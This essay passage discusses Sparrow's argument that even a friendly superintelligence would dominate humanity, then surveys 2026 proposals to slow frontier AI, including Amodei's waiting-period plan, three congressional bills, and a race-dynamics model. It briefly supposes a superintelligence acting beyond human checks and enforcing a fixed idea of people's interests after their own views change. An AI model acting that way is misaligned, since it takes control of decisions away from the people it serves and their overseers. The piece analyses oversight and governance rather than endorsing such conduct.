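Noë ends by asking whether the weak could persuade the strong that they matter. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher in Melbourne, argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people would be unfree even if they persuaded a superintelligence that they matter. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence try to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owner were kind.

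Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes, without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does interfere. For example, a dog with the run of the house is free to roam only until its owner closes a door. Pettit suggests testing whether people are free in this sense by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks we would always have a reason to flatter a superintelligence.

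Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when the people subject to it can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing whoever holds it. This would apply even to a friendly superintelligence that asked what we wanted and carried it out, like a good civil service, and writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that we could not check one. To leave us free, the machine would have to be incapable of wanting to harm us, because one that simply never wants to could still harm us if it wanted to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and he warns that a machine with a permanently fixed idea of our interests might keep enforcing it after our own idea had changed.

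Sparrow's conclusion depends on the machine being an agent. A dam above a town could drown everyone in it, but it doesn't dominate them, because it makes no decisions. Someone who accepts the argument from will could say that a superintelligence would be like the dam. But the machine's owner does make decisions, and would have the same unchecked power over everyone else that Sparrow fears the machine would have. Bryson wants clear ownership so that someone is always held responsible for what a machine does. With a machine this powerful, the rest of us might be unable to hold its owner responsible.

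Some people would accept less freedom in return for safety and plenty, and Sparrow's argument won't persuade anyone who thinks only welfare matters. He thinks a real risk of superintelligence gives those who care about freedom a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it. They would have to halt it while they still have the authority to decide what is allowed.

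## Proposals in 2026 to slow AI development

Sparrow wants people to halt research on superintelligence while they still can. The argument from permission assumes that people will stop if they have to, which means they must be able to stop and decide to do so in time. Developers and politicians began to test both conditions in 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

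### A letter from inside the companies

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's break-ins. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced, or "frontier", models. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The total reached 1,324 within days, according to Willison (2026).

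Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anybody to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which was just as conditional and placed the need "at some point in the future".

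The request is a problem for the argument from permission because it came from the people who would have to stop. Any of their companies can cancel its own training run, but none can easily check that its rivals have done the same. The West Point cadets who told Chalmers that America would not hold back had the same problem in mind. Still, the signatories evidently think the tools can be built.

### Amodei's plan

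Amodei called for a slowdown in September and published a fuller plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes laws with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

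1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank examiners do.
4. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
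5. An agency would block models that reached a set level of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh observes that the power to block training and the ability thresholds together come close to a licence to train. In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer. But thresholds need good tests, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods apply here too.

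Anthropic is already trying parts of the plan. It has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. He says the company may lengthen the wait, and he calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

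Anthropic can clearly slow itself down. Its choice of a 14-day wait suggests that competition affects how long it is willing to wait, though Amodei could fairly say that a long wait makes sense only if rivals have to wait too.

### What a 60 to 90 day wait would do

Suppose a developer would otherwise release a new generation every four months, or about 120 days. If all work on the next generation stopped during the wait, each generation would take 180 to 210 days, and the developer would release about two a year instead of three.

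Amodei's rule is milder than that, because staff can carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did, then w days with the old model achieve as much as w/r days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next generation by:

w × (1 − 1/r) days

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Days per generation, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
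|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 123 | 132 | 138 |
| 2 times | 127 | 150 | 165 |
| 10 times | 133 | 174 | 201 |

A wait delays the developer only a little while each model is a slightly better researcher than the last, but by nearly the wait's full length when each model is far better. This is sensible for a safety rule, because an intelligence explosion is also most likely then.

It would not stop an explosion, though. Take an extreme case in which every generation doubles the speed of research and the work needed for the next stays the same. Without a wait, the generations take 120, 60 and 30 days and so on, and infinitely many fit into 240 days. With a 60-day wait, the developer has finished only two by day 240. But it finishes the fifth on day 330 and the seventh on day 360, and the next few take about a week each. (Real training runs can last for months, which would slow both sequences.)

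Amodei says waiting periods would prevent self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". In this example, they delay the acceleration by some months. To prevent it, people would have to use those months to lengthen the wait or apply a threshold.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had proposed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the government could do before a model is ready for release.

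| Bill | Could the government stop a model? | Could it slow development? | Status on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Yes, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Not directly | Proposed, with no formal Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Yes, because a developer would need approval before release | Not directly | Introduced on 3 December |
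| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Yes, under government safety standards and through emergency orders | Yes, by limiting how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

Requiring approval before release does little by itself to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a developer can use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it. The SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly. It would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also hold a company to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim concludes that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

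None of the three is law. The MONITOR Act was introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. This Congress ends a month later, and its unfinished bills will lapse. On 19 November, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had published only an outline, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January. But Londono points out that a law would have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

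The SAFE AI Act might also take effect too late. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

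The government has some power in the meantime. Hashim writes that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. At the other extreme, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September proposal to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. This would write the third premise of the master-slave objection into law, since people would choose a limit short of superintelligence and promise to enforce it for ever.

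### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban. He wrote in 1993 that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Axios describes AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back.

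Whether that is the right description depends on how dangerous the race is to the winner. Suppose two developers are competing. Being alone in front is worth 100 to either, and sharing the lead is worth 50. If at least one of them races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 400. The average results for one developer are then:

| Chance of catastrophe | This developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
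|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race | 95 | 45.5 |
| 1% | Hold back | 50 | −4 |
| 20% | Race | 0 | −40 |
| 20% | Hold back | 50 | −80 |

With these numbers, the best strategy changes at 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, as Vinge supposed. At 20 per cent, a developer does best by copying its rival, so if each can see that the other has stopped, neither has a reason to start again. The tools that the July letter asked for could let them see this.

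The developers would also have to agree on how great the danger is. A developer that puts the risk at 1 per cent will race against one that puts it at 20 per cent. Parekh writes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September call within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Endorsing the call does not commit a developer to act on it, and three months earlier Scientific American had quoted the prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down".

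The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argues that technology doesn't develop on its own, and that people who talk as if it did lose sight of their own power to decide. AI is a good example because so few people make the decisions. Only a small number of companies can train a frontier model, and most of them depend on chips that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that wanted to slow AI could therefore identify which companies to approach.

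Lanier is right that people are making the choices, but we can't predict from this what they will choose. Every move in an arms race is a human decision, yet the people involved may find it very hard to stop. Control over chips is also imperfect. In December, members of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known about it.

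### Earlier technologies

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than we would expect if Vinge were right about every powerful technology. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track, much as regulators might track advanced chips. But this restraint mostly kept new countries from getting the bomb, whereas the proposals of 2026 have to slow those already in the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons, went on to build tens of thousands of warheads between them.

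Genetic engineering is a closer parallel to Amodei's plan. In 1974 leading biologists called a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and work resumed under safety rules within about two years. They had much less to lose by waiting than an AI company does today, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed then.

Biological weapons are the most discouraging case. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. These cases count against Vinge's claim that banning a technology only means somebody else gets it, but they give little reason to trust an agreement that nobody can verify.

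### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them, and no government can be sure of finding them all. A waiting period is also hard to enforce, because people can use the model to help develop its successor the day they download it.

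Open-weight models weaken control over the use of existing systems more than control over the development of stronger ones. A government could still forbid a developer to publish its next model, and training a much stronger one would take a great many chips. Open-weight models matter more if developers who are behind catch up while the leaders pause.

The companies disagree about how far to restrict these models. Willison describes a July letter defending the models, which Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement three days later, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban, but warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It also asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's better one. Distillation would make a leading company lose more of its advantage by waiting, because followers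 could keep learning from its released models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He means that an industry is shaping the rules to suit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also found that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

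The suspicion has some basis. In June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

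The November plan fits the charge less well. It exempts companies far behind the frontier, leaves states free to pass stricter laws and would let the government cancel Anthropic's own training runs. A leading company could still profit from rules that kept its closest competitors from catching up. But the usual remedy for capture is to have someone else write the rules. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups such as Public Citizen and Consumer Reports asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Someone who shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic could just as well conclude that the rules should be stricter.

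### Who is the master?

The argument from permission is most convincing when one party controls the machine. With several developers, the most capable machine will tend to come from the one least willing to stop. If each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. For ten developers it is 35 per cent. In practice, developers watch one another closely, so their decisions are not independent, and they might all stop or all continue.

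Amodei's plan calls for a law, which would replace many of these decisions with one. This is its main difference from *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published the same day. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards work. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh points out that the essay proposes no government role or means of enforcement, so each company would still judge its own machines.

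Even an American law wouldn't bind other countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and he wants to protect that lead with export controls on chips. The lead gives America some time to be cautious. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets America back 45 days per generation, so four generations would use up a six-month lead. America would then have to give up the wait, accept falling behind or reach an agreement with China. Amodei also wants talks on safety, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't let either side check what the other is training.

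Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Its American rivals, usually no more than a few months behind or ahead, would still be free to continue.
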